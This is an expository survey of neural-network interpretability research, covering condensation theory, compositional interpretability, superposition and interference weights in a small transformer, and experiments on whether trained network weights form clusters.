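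The agreement theorem concerns two perfect condensations of the same given variables. For any set of questions, the latents tagged with at least those questions in one condensation determine, as a group, the corresponding group in the other, and vice versa. An approximate version covers condensations that score well but not perfectly, and allows for information that has leaked into neighbouring latents.

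The guarantee covers bundles of latents, but individual latents can still look very different. Alice might store N₁ as it is, while Bob stores a scrambled version. He flips each of its two bits whenever a particular bit of G is a one. Bob's pieces still take five bits for either question and seven for both, so his condensation is perfect too. Yet his scrambled piece, on its own, is statistically independent of N₁. Anyone who has G can undo the scrambling, but a researcher who examined Bob's pieces one at a time would conclude that they contain no information about N₁.

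G is a natural latent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense because it accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share and can be determined from either one alone. The shared piece of a perfect condensation is always a natural latent when there are only two given variables. A condensation of more variables can have several layers of shared pieces, each shared by a different group of variables.

It also has the same difficulties as natural latents. In the earlier example, the weather on two days matches 90 per cent of the time. If we store each day separately, someone who asks about both must read 0.53 bits more than necessary. If we store today's weather under both days, with a note of whether tomorrow is different, someone who asks only about tomorrow must read 0.47 bits more than necessary. These amounts equal the errors we found before.

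Demski notes that some data have no perfect condensation, even approximately. For example, suppose you flip two coins and set a third to heads if they match and tails otherwise. Any two of the coins are independent, so no shared piece of information could be computed from each coin alone. That leaves one piece per coin, and answering a question about all three takes three bits, although two bits would be enough to determine all three coins.

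### How much of the world condenses?

To handle realistic cases, *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) uses a looser property called almost perfect condensation. It requires that there be fairly few latents, that each latent be recoverable from enough of the observations it bears on, and that groups of latents depend on each other only through the latents they share. If the latents in both condensations are also well separated, with tags that differ by a wide margin, they should match one to one. Without that separation, each latent in one condensation is determined by a few latents from the other, which is a much weaker result than having the same concepts.

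Attempts to separate latents can easily fail. Eisenstat imagines a picture of a tree, with one latent for its rough position and shape and others for its branches. If the tree is much larger than any branch, someone can judge its overall shape without looking at a particular branch. But if one branch makes up much of the tree, they have to look at that branch to judge the shape, so its latent can't be cleanly separated from the one for the whole tree.

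A random walk, in which a point moves up or down by one at each step, poses a different problem. One person might summarise the walk by its position halfway through, then a quarter and three quarters of the way through, and so on, while another might choose different times. Both summaries are sensible, and each variable in one can be roughly predicted from a few in the other, but it may have no exact counterpart there. Eisenstat asks whether anything better is possible and leaves the question open. He gives an example of almost perfect condensation, in which each observation is the sum of rolls of several biased dice, but describes it as rather artificial.

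*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* explains why the version of the theory that uses actual strings of bits has trouble even with the bent coin. Ideally, one string would record that heads comes up 70 per cent of the time, and each flip would have its own string. But a string holds at least one bit, so knowing the bias can't shorten the record of a single flip. The condensation must either leave out the bias or record flips in groups, in which case looking up one flip means reading its whole group. One possible fix is to have the shared string assign probabilities to the other strings and to score them by those probabilities.

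A perfect condensation could still be unreadable. The theory treats all 40,320 ways of labelling the eight values of G as the same and ignores how long the clerk takes to decode them. Demski lists this neglect of computation among the theory's main limits. In his account, the given variables are also questions someone already wants answered, so the theory starts with a conceptual scheme and extends it. A list of weights doesn't come with such questions. Demski suggests using a network's activations as the given variables, which would provide some questions, but they would be about units that may themselves have no clear meaning.

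### Building human readers into the code

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, keep description length as the goal but impose structure on what counts as an explanation. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps between them. Three of their definitions do most of the work:

- A compositional model is a diagram of boxes joined by wires, together with the function that each box computes. In a neural network, a box might be a layer or a single unit.
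- A compositional interpretation gives the boxes descriptions in human terms. The description a box gets from its place in the diagram must agree with the one it gets from its function.
- An interpretation is compositionally faithful if each description is detailed enough to rebuild that box's function to within a chosen error. "A mathematical function" is a true description of every box, and it fails this test.

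The two-part code then applies to the explanation itself. The model M is the explanation, and the data D are what the network computes. L(M) is the length of the explanation, and L(D | M) is the length of the corrections needed to recover the network from it. Because researchers have access to the whole network and no measurement noise to allow for, Gauderis and colleagues set the largest acceptable error in advance and look for the shortest explanation within that limit.

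Nobody knows how to count the bits in a human explanation, so they prove an upper limit:

L(explanation) ≤ L_rep + L_int

Representation complexity, L_rep, measures how much description is needed to specify the diagram and the function in each box. Interpretation complexity, L_int, measures how much explanation is needed to connect those functions to human concepts. A computer can measure L_rep, but L_int depends on the reader.

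A compressive refinement redraws the diagram so that the network does the same thing and L_rep does not increase. To illustrate, Gauderis and colleagues take a linear classifier with 64 inputs that recognises two animals and two colours. They charge 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire:

| Version | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| one large box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
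| animal and colour share a four-number bottleneck | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| only animal uses the bottleneck | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The final version is the most readable because its animal and colour parts are no longer connected. But separating them accounts for only 80 of the 352 bits saved, and it was possible only because the colour part never needed the bottleneck.

The classifier's description can be made even shorter by the same accounting. Everything in it is linear, so the two boxes on the animal side can be multiplied into a single box of 64 weights, which reduces the total to 1,136 bits. The outputs stay the same, and the diagram is even simpler. But if the network really does compute four intermediate numbers to identify the animal, the shorter description leaves them out. Comparing only final outputs would allow this change. Requiring a match for every original box would forbid it,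 but would also rule out simplifications that cross the boundaries between boxes. Gauderis and colleagues recognise that the more freely a method may redraw a network, the harder it becomes to trace the result back to the original.

Their main result on refinement, the parsimony criterion, is that a compressive refinement does not increase the total L_rep + L_int exactly when L_rep falls by at least as much as L_int rises. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, and is useful mainly as a reminder that a shorter description can be harder to understand, for instance when a refinement replaces simple linear parts with fewer nonlinear ones. The total is also only an upper limit on the length of the best human explanation, so lowering it doesn't prove that this explanation has become shorter.

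Gauderis and colleagues state conditions under which compression is guaranteed to help. The code must give shorter descriptions to models that people find easier to interpret, so that whenever L_rep goes down, L_int does not go up. But this assumes an answer to the question, because constructing such a code requires knowing in advance which networks people find easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues suggest favouring sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical models, on the conjecture that most important behaviour of an intelligent system is humanly understandable. This conjecture plays much the same role as human-compatibility in Wentworth's hypothesis. The theorems hold whether or not the conjecture is true, but without it there is little reason to expect any particular code to have the required property.

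They also need some assurance that breaking a network into simple boxes won't produce an impossibly large diagram, so they cite a result that every efficiently computable function can be split into small functions of a few variables each. The number of these small functions grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But efficiently computable functions include ciphers and circuits with a billion gates, and a person could understand each gate in such a circuit without knowing what the circuit was for.

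Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power, so they model people poorly. They point to epiplexity, a recent measure of how much structure an observer with limited computation can extract, as a possible replacement. Under the standard measure, the few pages of code that regenerate the modular-addition network are an excellent description of it, because a reader with unlimited computing power could work through the training mentally.

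## Can compression make weights harder to understand?

A trained network may itself be a short description of the unreadable kind. If a network stores more features than it has units, one can imagine a larger network that gives every feature its own unit, and think of the real one as a compressed copy. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* turns this picture into a measurement. It uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate pᵢ, the share of all activation that belongs to each feature *i*, and then computes

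F = e^H(p), with H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and ψ = F / N

F is the effective number of features and N is the number of units. When the three colours are equally common in the lamp network, F is 3 and ψ is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means features have to overlap, so the copy loses something.

Shrinking a network doesn't always push the ratio ψ above 1. The same paper describes small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. The reversal network started with 45 dimensions but had only about 12 effective features. Narrowing it towards 12 dimensions removed spare capacity. Below that, performance fell and then collapsed, and ψ never passed 1. This is probably because these tasks need most of their features on every input, whereas most features of language are absent from most sentences.

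People find packed representations harder to read. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) review older experiments on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Participants had to spot an intruder placed among several words that scored highly on one of these numbers. In one experiment, their precision was 46 per cent for dense embeddings of 300 numbers and 92 per cent for sparse embeddings, in which most numbers are zero. Yet the two kinds predicted human behaviour and brain activity about equally well.

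A network can pack many features into fewer dimensions without destroying them. Shi and colleagues report that if at most *k* of *d* features are active at once, a width proportional to *k* log(*d*/*k*) is enough to recover them with a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations. A single linear readout that works for every combination of features needs a width nearly proportional to *k*². But even a perfect list of features would not make the weights readable, because the network also packs the connections between features.

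### Connections between unrelated features

A virtual weight is the total effect of one feature on another along a given path through the network. To find it, multiply the weights along each route and add up the routes. From the green lamp to the red output, network A has −0.50 × 1.00 through unit 1 and 0.87 × 0.00 through unit 2, which makes −0.50. The full set is:

| Lamp | Red output | Green output | Blue output |
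|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| green | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| blue | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The three 1.0s perform the network's task. The six −0.5s connect different colours, and they would be there even if the lamps went on and off independently, because three arrows in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another. Network B has exactly the same virtual weights, so they avoid the problem that turning the axes caused for raw weights. However, someone has to know the features before they can work out the virtual weights.

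Because of these unwanted connections, red and green come out at half strength when both are lit. Deleting the virtual weight from green to red would restore the red output, but no change to the six real weights can delete it alone. Deleting even one of the −0.5s would leave a table of rank three, and a network with two units can only produce a table of rank two.

A cleverer arrangement wouldn't help either. For *d* arrows of length 1 in *m* dimensions, the squared overlaps between different arrows add up to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*, a bound that Shi and colleagues derive as follows:

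1. Put all the overlaps in a *d* by *d* table. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the diagonal adds up to *d*.
2. The table has at most *m* non-zero eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions), and these also add up to *d*.
3. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the same total as the squares of all the entries. This total is smallest when the *m* eigenvalues are equal, at *d*²/*m*.
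4. Subtracting the *d* ones on the diagonal leaves *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*.

For the lamps the bound is 1.5, and the squares of their six overlaps of −0.5 add up to exactly 1.5. A network that has to keep all its features at full length therefore needs more units to get below that bound. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025), spreading a fixed number of weights over more units reduced interference and improved performance.

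### A circuit with a known answer

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the unwanted connections interference weights in their informal note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They trained a network to imitate a circuit they had made up, so they knew which connections were real. The circuit has 128 inputs and 128 outputs, divided into eight separate blocks. They filled in about a tenth of the possible connections within each block, or roughly 200 in all. The network, which has a bottleneck of 16 units, has 16,384 virtual weights, about 80 for every real connection. Everything has to pass through those 16 units, even though the network has some 4,000 weights of its own, far more than the 200 connections it was trained to imitate.

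The real and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small ones would not have isolated the circuit. In a simpler version, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, two networks with different random starts had similar real weights but unrelated interference weights. This would be expected if real weights reflect the task and interference weights reflect how the features happened to be packed together. But both networks were given the same simple circuit to imitate, so the result is weak evidence about how similar the weights would be in networks that weren't.

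Interference can mean the difference between a virtual weight and its value in the uncompressed network, or it can mean any virtual weight whose removal does not raise the loss. If packing shrinks a real connection from 0.8 to 0.5, the 0.3 reduction is interference under the first definition. None of the weight is interference under the second, because removing it would raise the loss. The second definition is easier to use, since applying the first to a language model would require training the uncompressed network.

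In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reproduced the toy network, holding the weights into the bottleneck fixed. They objected that removing weights one at a time misses how the weights interact, so they instead learned a score for every virtual weight. They trained the scores so that keeping only the highest-scoring weights would give a low loss, however many were kept. Some of the pruned networks had a lower loss than the intact one. In this toy network, at least, some connections increase the loss, and a method that uses only the circuit's inputs and outputs can find them.

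Olah, Turner and Conerly themselves raise a flaw in the picture of a clean circuit plus noise. Suppose a network has to double each of two features and stores them as opposite directions in one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If the compressed weight were the sum of a separate weight for each feature, it would be 4. Anyone who divides the weights into parts, as in parameter decomposition, has to decide whether this weight is one part or two.

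### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a network trained on real text and computer code. The network is a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It sends all its information through a channel 256 numbers wide. Four attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a layer of 1,024 ordinary units does further processing.

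Those units respond to mixtures of features, so Turner and colleagues replaced them with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to imitate a layer using more units that are less often active. This one has 4,096 features. A correction term adds back whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so the rewritten network makes exactly the same predictions as the original. Its virtual weights fall into six families (the 5,120 inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text):

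| What the virtual weights connect | Calculation | Millions |
|---|---|---|
| current token or position to next token | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| current token or position to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| feature to next token | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| attended token or position to next token | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| attended token or position to feature | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
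| pairs of tokens or positions, to set where a head attends | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 |

There are about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the original number of weights. They can't vary freely, because changing one of the 256 numbers that represent a token changes thousands of them at once.

### The largest weight from "IN"

When the text so far is "ACETYLCHOLIN", the last token is "IN" and the network correctly predicts "E", though none of its paths would do so alone. The direct path from the current token and position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention heads give theirs to "ely", and the layer of units gives its highest to "ATION". "E" has the highest combined score because all three score it fairly highly.

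The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to a next token is the one to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so this weight makes predictions worse whenever it affects them. Anyone reading the weights from "IN" in order of size would see this one first.

Turner and colleagues use two other measures. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the output probabilities. It approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight:

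effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here *a* lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and Var_p is the variance of those amounts, with each token counted in proportion to its probability *p*. (This is a Fisher estimate, named after a standard measure of how sensitive probabilities are to small changes.) For a weight *w* that leads directly to output token *j*, the formula becomes

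½ × w² × average of s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where *s* is the activation at the source, in this case 1 if the current token is "IN" and 0 if not. Suppose "IN" makes up one token in a thousand. A weight of 2 towards a token that the other paths hold down to a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0000002. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.00008, which is 400 times as large.

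Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one removes the weight. For the same kind of weight it equals

average of [ ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + s·w if j is the right answer ]

The logarithm accounts for the probability that removing the weight frees for other tokens, and the last term accounts for the support that *j* loses when it is the correct next token. In the example, suppose the target of the weight of 2 never comes next. Removing that weight then lowers the loss by about 0.00009 each time "IN" appears, so the weight is harmful. If the target of the weight of 1 comes next a fifth of the time, removing that weight raises the loss by 0.065.

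The two measures are closely related. If a network's probabilities matched the true frequencies in every context, removing a weight would raise the average loss by exactly the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. This divergence is never negative, so no weight could be harmful. A weight can be harmful only if some of the network's predictions differ from the true frequencies, for instance if it gives "utions" any probability after "IN".

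Estimating effectiveness takes little enough compute that Turner and colleagues did it for every virtual weight, using 537 million tokens. Helpfulness usually takes too much compute to estimate for every weight, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and finding out which effect is larger takes a great many tokens. They therefore measured helpfulness for selected examples and for random samples of weights, using a billion tokens for the samples.

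### What sorting by size gets wrong

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible upper-case continuations. "Utions" drops to about a thousandth of the top tokens' effectiveness.

A feature's largest weights are sometimes helpful. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the opening bytes of Chinese characters. But another responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, and its largest weights lead to Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves the Arabic ones down the list but still leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

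One feature responds to line breaks inside lists of declarations in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but positions also reach the feature through the attention heads, which nearly cancels this effect. Someone reading only the largest weights might therefore wrongly conclude that the feature tracks location. The weights that matter most include negative ones from spaces and other white space. Attention to the surrounding code raises the feature's activation, and these negative weights suppress it everywhere except at line breaks.

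Helpful and harmful weights occur across the whole range of sizes. Effectiveness separates them better than size does, though not completely. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the least effective made almost no difference to the loss, those in the middle included both helpful and harmful weights, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

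This counts against reading a network's structure from its largest connections, even when the things they connect have clear meanings. Raw weights connect things without such clear meanings, and in ordinary networks they are rarely readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights and had a language model describe the contexts in which each one mattered. The descriptions held up reliably on new text for 1.5 and 0.4 per cent of the weights in two ordinary transformers, compared with 10 and 15 per cent in two transformers trained to have few connections.

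### How much is left after pruning?

Much of the apparent complexity can go. Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text in nats, the unit that comes with natural logarithms:

| Share removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

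The intact network has a loss of 3.38, and guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens would give 8.32. Removing 85 per cent of the virtual weights therefore erases 1.4 per cent of the network's improvement over guessing. Removing the smallest weights first did much worse.

The simpler model underneath is still large. Its 50 million connections are 17 times the original number of weights, and keeping only 1 per cent of connections, which roughly matches the original number, badly damages the predictions. This may be because so many weights are helpful. In a sample of 7,765 weights, tens of per cent were helpful even when Turner and colleagues counted only those whose helpfulness they could statistically distinguish from zero. Without that restriction, about 48 per cent had positive helpfulness, but measurement noise would make about half of all useless weights look helpful.

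In the sample, 2.4 per cent of the weights supplied 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, which would correspond to about 8 million weights in the whole network. Reaching 99 per cent takes 13.6 per cent of the weights, or about 45 million. Even 8 million is nearly three times the original number of weights. The total effect of the harmful weights was only about 8 per cent as large as that of the helpful ones, so interference seems to be a bigger problem for people reading the weights than for the network's performance.

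Counting connections probably exaggerates the complexity. All 331 million virtual weights can be computed from the 2.9 million original ones and a couple of million more in the transcoder. Measured in bits, the original network is a much shorter description than the virtual weights, which include a separate number for each connection and specify where it starts and ends.

### One layer and one choice of parts

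Turner and colleagues chose a tiny network because their measurements require too much computation for large ones. It lacks the normalisation layers that most transformers have, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. The evidence from larger models is only suggestive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together.

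The transcoder is also imperfect. Some of its features respond to several unrelated things, and the attention heads probably do too. This can't explain the "utions" example, which connects one token directly to another, but it may explain why so many helpful weights remain. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking weights would shrink the network much further. But Arora and colleagues' objection applies here. Both measures consider one weight at a time, and scoring weights jointly might find a smaller set.

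Turner and colleagues think a different choice of parts is more promising. If the network treats tokens according to their language or part of speech, a single connection from "ends a word" to "begins a word" could replace a huge number of connections between particular tokens. Another option, described in *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, is to train the replacement features with most of their virtual weights fixed at exactly zero, so nobody has to choose a cut-off afterwards.

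Interference also depends on the text used to measure it. A connection that never matters in training may matter on unusual inputs, and one hypothesis is that interference explains adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. If interference were the whole explanation, training networks to resist such attacks should reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that this training raised the number of effective features to as much as double on simple tasks and lowered it by up to 60 per cent on harder ones. Larger networks tended towards a rise. Olah, Turner and Conerly think it likely that alignment research can largely ignore interference weights, but are not fully convinced.

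Overlap between features can be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress and then reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. Words that often occur together ended up with overlapping directions, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The virtual weight between them was useful even though it existed because the words shared space. Sharing also reduces the sum of squared weights, from about 10,000 when every word is stored separately to about *m* when all the words are projected onto *m* common directions.

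With 200 units, the words formed visible clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. With 800 units, the clusters were weaker, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a smaller experiment, 12 features with a circular pattern of correlations formed a circle under tight compression. With 12 units, each feature's direction was at right angles to all the others, and the circle disappeared from the weights.

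## Do the weights of trained networks fall into clusters?

Most individual weights are hard to interpret, but a network could still have understandable structure on a larger scale. People can maintain a program of a million lines because it consists of parts that work mostly independently. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) distinguishes two requirements for a neural network to be organised this way. Its units must form structurally separate groups, and each group must specialise in some function. The weights alone can only show whether the groups are structurally separate.

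### Turning a network into a graph

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. Each unit is a point. Each weight is a line whose strength is the weight's absolute value, so −3 counts as much as 3. A unit's degree is the total strength of its connections, and a group's volume is the sum of its units' degrees. To score a division into groups, they used the normalised cut, or n-cut:

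n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest of the network) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W is the total strength of the connections that leave group Xᵢ, and a lower n-cut means a cleaner division. Dividing by volume discourages splitting off one weakly connected unit, which would keep W low without producing a useful division.

Take a network with two inputs, a1 and a2, and two outputs, b1 and b2:

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 4 | 1 |
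| a2 | 1 | 4 |

Every unit has degree 5. If we group a1 with b1 and a2 with b2, each group has a volume of 10, and the connections leaving it have a total weight of 2. The n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. If all four weights were 2.5, the same groups would have an n-cut of 5/10 + 5/10 = 1.0, and no other division into two groups would have a lower one.

The n-cut is easier to interpret when divided by the number of groups. The result is the probability that a connection leads out of its group, if we pick a group at random and then pick one of its units' connections, with stronger connections more likely to be picked. This probability is 20 per cent for the first network and 50 per cent for the second.

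Nobody can try every division of a network with nearly 2,000 units, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds a good division but not necessarily the best one:

1. Put the connection strengths in a table A, with a row and a column for every unit, and the degrees on the diagonal of a second table D.
2. Compute the normalised Laplacian, I − D⁻¹A, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Find the *k* eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues, where *k* is the number of groups wanted. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every unit, and when its eigenvalue is small, strongly connected units tend to get similar numbers.
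4. Treat each unit's *k* numbers as its position in space, and group nearby units with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

In the example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same value for every unit. The next eigenvalue is 0.4, and its eigenvector is 1 for a1 and b1 and −1 for a2 and b2. These signs divide the units the same way we did by eye.

### Why the weights need shuffling

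A low n-cut may arise only because some weights are much larger than others. There are six ways to arrange the values 4, 4, 1 and 1 in the table. In two of them, the 4s lie on a diagonal, and the best division into two groups has an n-cut of 0.4. In the other four, both 4s belong to the same input or the same output, and the best n-cut is about 1.10, which is worse than for equal weights. A random arrangement therefore has a one in three chance of being as clusterable as the original, so a score of 0.4 would be weak evidence that training had arranged the weights.

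Filan and colleagues therefore measured both absolute clusterability, which is the n-cut itself, and relative clusterability, which compares the n-cut with those of copies of the network with the weights in each layer randomly shuffled. They usually made 50 copies. A network whose weights were already in random order would have a lower n-cut than all 50 copies about one time in 51.

### Fully connected networks

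Their main experiments used multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. These had four hidden layers of 256 units and classified either handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) or pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). Some trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each step, and others with an L1 or L2 penalty, which discourages large weights by their absolute or squared size. After ordinary training, further training with gradual pruning removed 90 per cent of the weights. Filan and colleagues measured clusterability before and after pruning, dividing each network into 12 groups. The table has the averages for digits, with five networks per row:

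| Training | Pruned? | N-cut | N-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | no | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| dropout | no | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | no | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | no | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| plain | yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| dropout | yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

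Networks trained with neither penalty showed relative clusterability every time, and the clothing networks followed the same pattern. Dropout strengthened the effect, especially after pruning. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), pointed out that this was unexpected, because dropout should encourage units to rely on many others instead of a few.

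The clusters are statistically real but far from separate, and the 2020 version describes its own networks as "still rather monolithic" in absolute terms. Before training, the n-cut was between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86 per cent of a typical group's connection strength led out of the group. Dropout with pruning was the most clusterable row that passed the shuffle test every time, and its figure was still 70 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the shuffled copies. A researcher who studied one of these groups in isolation would ignore most of its units' connection strength.

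Strangely, the L1 networks were hardly more clusterable after pruning than before training, while their shuffled copies were extremely clusterable. L1 penalties leave a few large weights among many tiny ones, and scattering the large ones at random probably creates small groups of units with almost no connection to the rest. Similarly, a few units became nearly disconnected in some of the trained L2 networks, which brought their n-cuts close to zero. Filan and colleagues replaced those networks by training again until the n-cut was well above zero. This was reasonable, but it means the L2 rows leave out some outcomes of training.

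The number of groups also matters. Results with four, seven and ten groups resembled those with 12, but with two groups, none of 40 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled copies. This is probably because the best way to divide a layered network in two is to separate its early layers from its late ones. Shuffling weights within layers doesn't change that division. The measured n-cuts were between 0.31 and 0.33, close to the 0.34 that cutting between the first and second hidden layers would give if all the weights had the same strength.

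Results were less consistent on harder images. The 2020 version also reports results for MLPs trained on shrunken, greyscale images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Without dropout, only one of ten networks was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies, and five were *less* clusterable than all of them. With dropout, nine of ten were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies.

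### Where the clusters come from

Clusters might be a side effect of the training procedure, regardless of what the network learns. Filan and colleagues tested this by training MLPs on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, too many for the networks to memorise. These networks did no better than guessing, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. The researchers then trained networks for longer on only 3,000 noise images. Without dropout, all ten networks memorised the labels and had a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy. Their n-cut averaged 8.75, compared with 9.15 for the copies, a slightly larger gap than for networks trained on handwritten digits.

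So clusters of this kind develop when a network learns, even if what it learns involves no concept. Random pixels with random labels contain no natural abstractions. If memorising them produces clusters as strong as learning digits does, the clusters in the digit networks are not by themselves evidence of shared concepts.

Pruning could also have created the clusters through the pattern of connections it left. Filan and colleagues tested this by shuffling the remaining weights among the remaining connections. The resulting networks were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones, so the pattern of connections explained part of the clustering. The trained networks were more clusterable still, so the placement of larger and smaller weights within that pattern also mattered.

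Clusters may also form when a task has parts that a network can handle separately. The "halves" data sets test this by putting two narrowed images side by side. In one version, both halves show the same digit, which the network has to name. In the other, the digits are independent and the network has to give the last digit of their sum, so it would make sense to process the halves separately and combine the results at the end. The results for digits fit this idea well. After pruning, the n-cut was 8.92 for matching digits, against 9.04 for shuffled copies of the networks, and 8.46 for independent digits, against 9.18 for shuffled copies. With images of clothes, where class numbers took the place of digits, the gap between the networks and their shuffled copies was again wider for independent halves (0.41 against 0.35), but the n-cut was higher than for matching halves.

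Two further tasks gave conflicting evidence. One group of networks computed 512 polynomials of two variables, all built from the same few terms, such as *x*² and *x*²*y*, so a network could compute each term once and reuse it. After pruning, the plain networks had an n-cut of 8.01, against 9.30 for shuffled copies, and even the L1 networks passed the shuffle test. The other group classified a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines. Their n-cut was 7.96 or 8.26, depending on how the labels were assigned, which is between the 8.88 of networks trained only on digits and the 7.36 of networks trained only on lines. If separate regions handled separate kinds of input, the networks trained on the mixture should have been more clusterable than either.

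### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks (CNNs) apply the same small filters across an image. The output of one filter is called a channel. In the graph for a CNN, each point is a channel, and the strength of the connection between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights that link them. Filan and colleagues left the input and the fully connected layers at the end out of the graph.

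The MLP results mostly did not hold in small CNNs with three convolutional layers. None of 40 pruned networks was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies. On digits, plain pruned CNNs had an n-cut of 10.46, while their copies averaged 10.03, so training left the weights less clustered than chance. Before pruning, every L2 network was more clusterable than all its copies, the reverse of L2's effect in MLPs, but only three of the other 30 networks were.

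For CNNs, the counterpart of the halves data was the "stack" data, which put the two images in separate input channels. Networks trained on independent images were somewhat more clusterable than those trained on matching ones, but only four of ten were more clusterable than all their copies before pruning, and none were afterwards.

VGG networks are larger CNNs with many layers. Without pruning, one of 25 VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 passed. After pruning, nine of 25 passed, all of them trained with dropout. Pruned networks trained with dropout alone had an n-cut of 6.34, against 7.98 for their copies, a bigger difference than in any of the digit networks that passed. The plain pruned networks had an n-cut of 8.13, against 3.60 for their copies.

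Filan and colleagues also examined six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This time they made 100 shuffled copies of each. Five networks were more clusterable than all 100, and the sixth, Inception-V3, was more clusterable than all but one. The differences are often tiny:

| Network | N-cut | N-cut of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
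| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 |

In ResNet-50, 34.4 per cent of the groups' connection strength leads outside the group, compared with an average of 34.9 per cent in copies with shuffled weights. This difference is about 60 standard deviations, so it is certainly not due to chance, but it is small. Nearly all of the network's clusterability comes from its design and the sizes of its weights, which shuffling preserves, and very little comes from where training put each weight.

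### Making clusters on purpose

A different kind of training might produce clean clusters even if ordinary training does not. Filan and colleagues tried two methods, one of which penalizes the eigenvalues of the Laplacian. Small eigenvalues mean that a graph is easy to divide. In the four-unit example, the second eigenvalue equals the n-cut, which is 0.4 for the clustered weights and 1.0 for the equal ones.

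Training could lower the penalty by rescaling units without separating anything. In a network with ReLU units, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving all the weights out of it changes the graph but not what the network computes. Filan and colleagues prevented this by resetting the incoming weights of each hidden unit to a fixed overall size after every training step. Rescaling is also a problem for n-cuts in general because, like the choice of axes in lamp networks A and B, it can give different clusters to two networks that behave identically.

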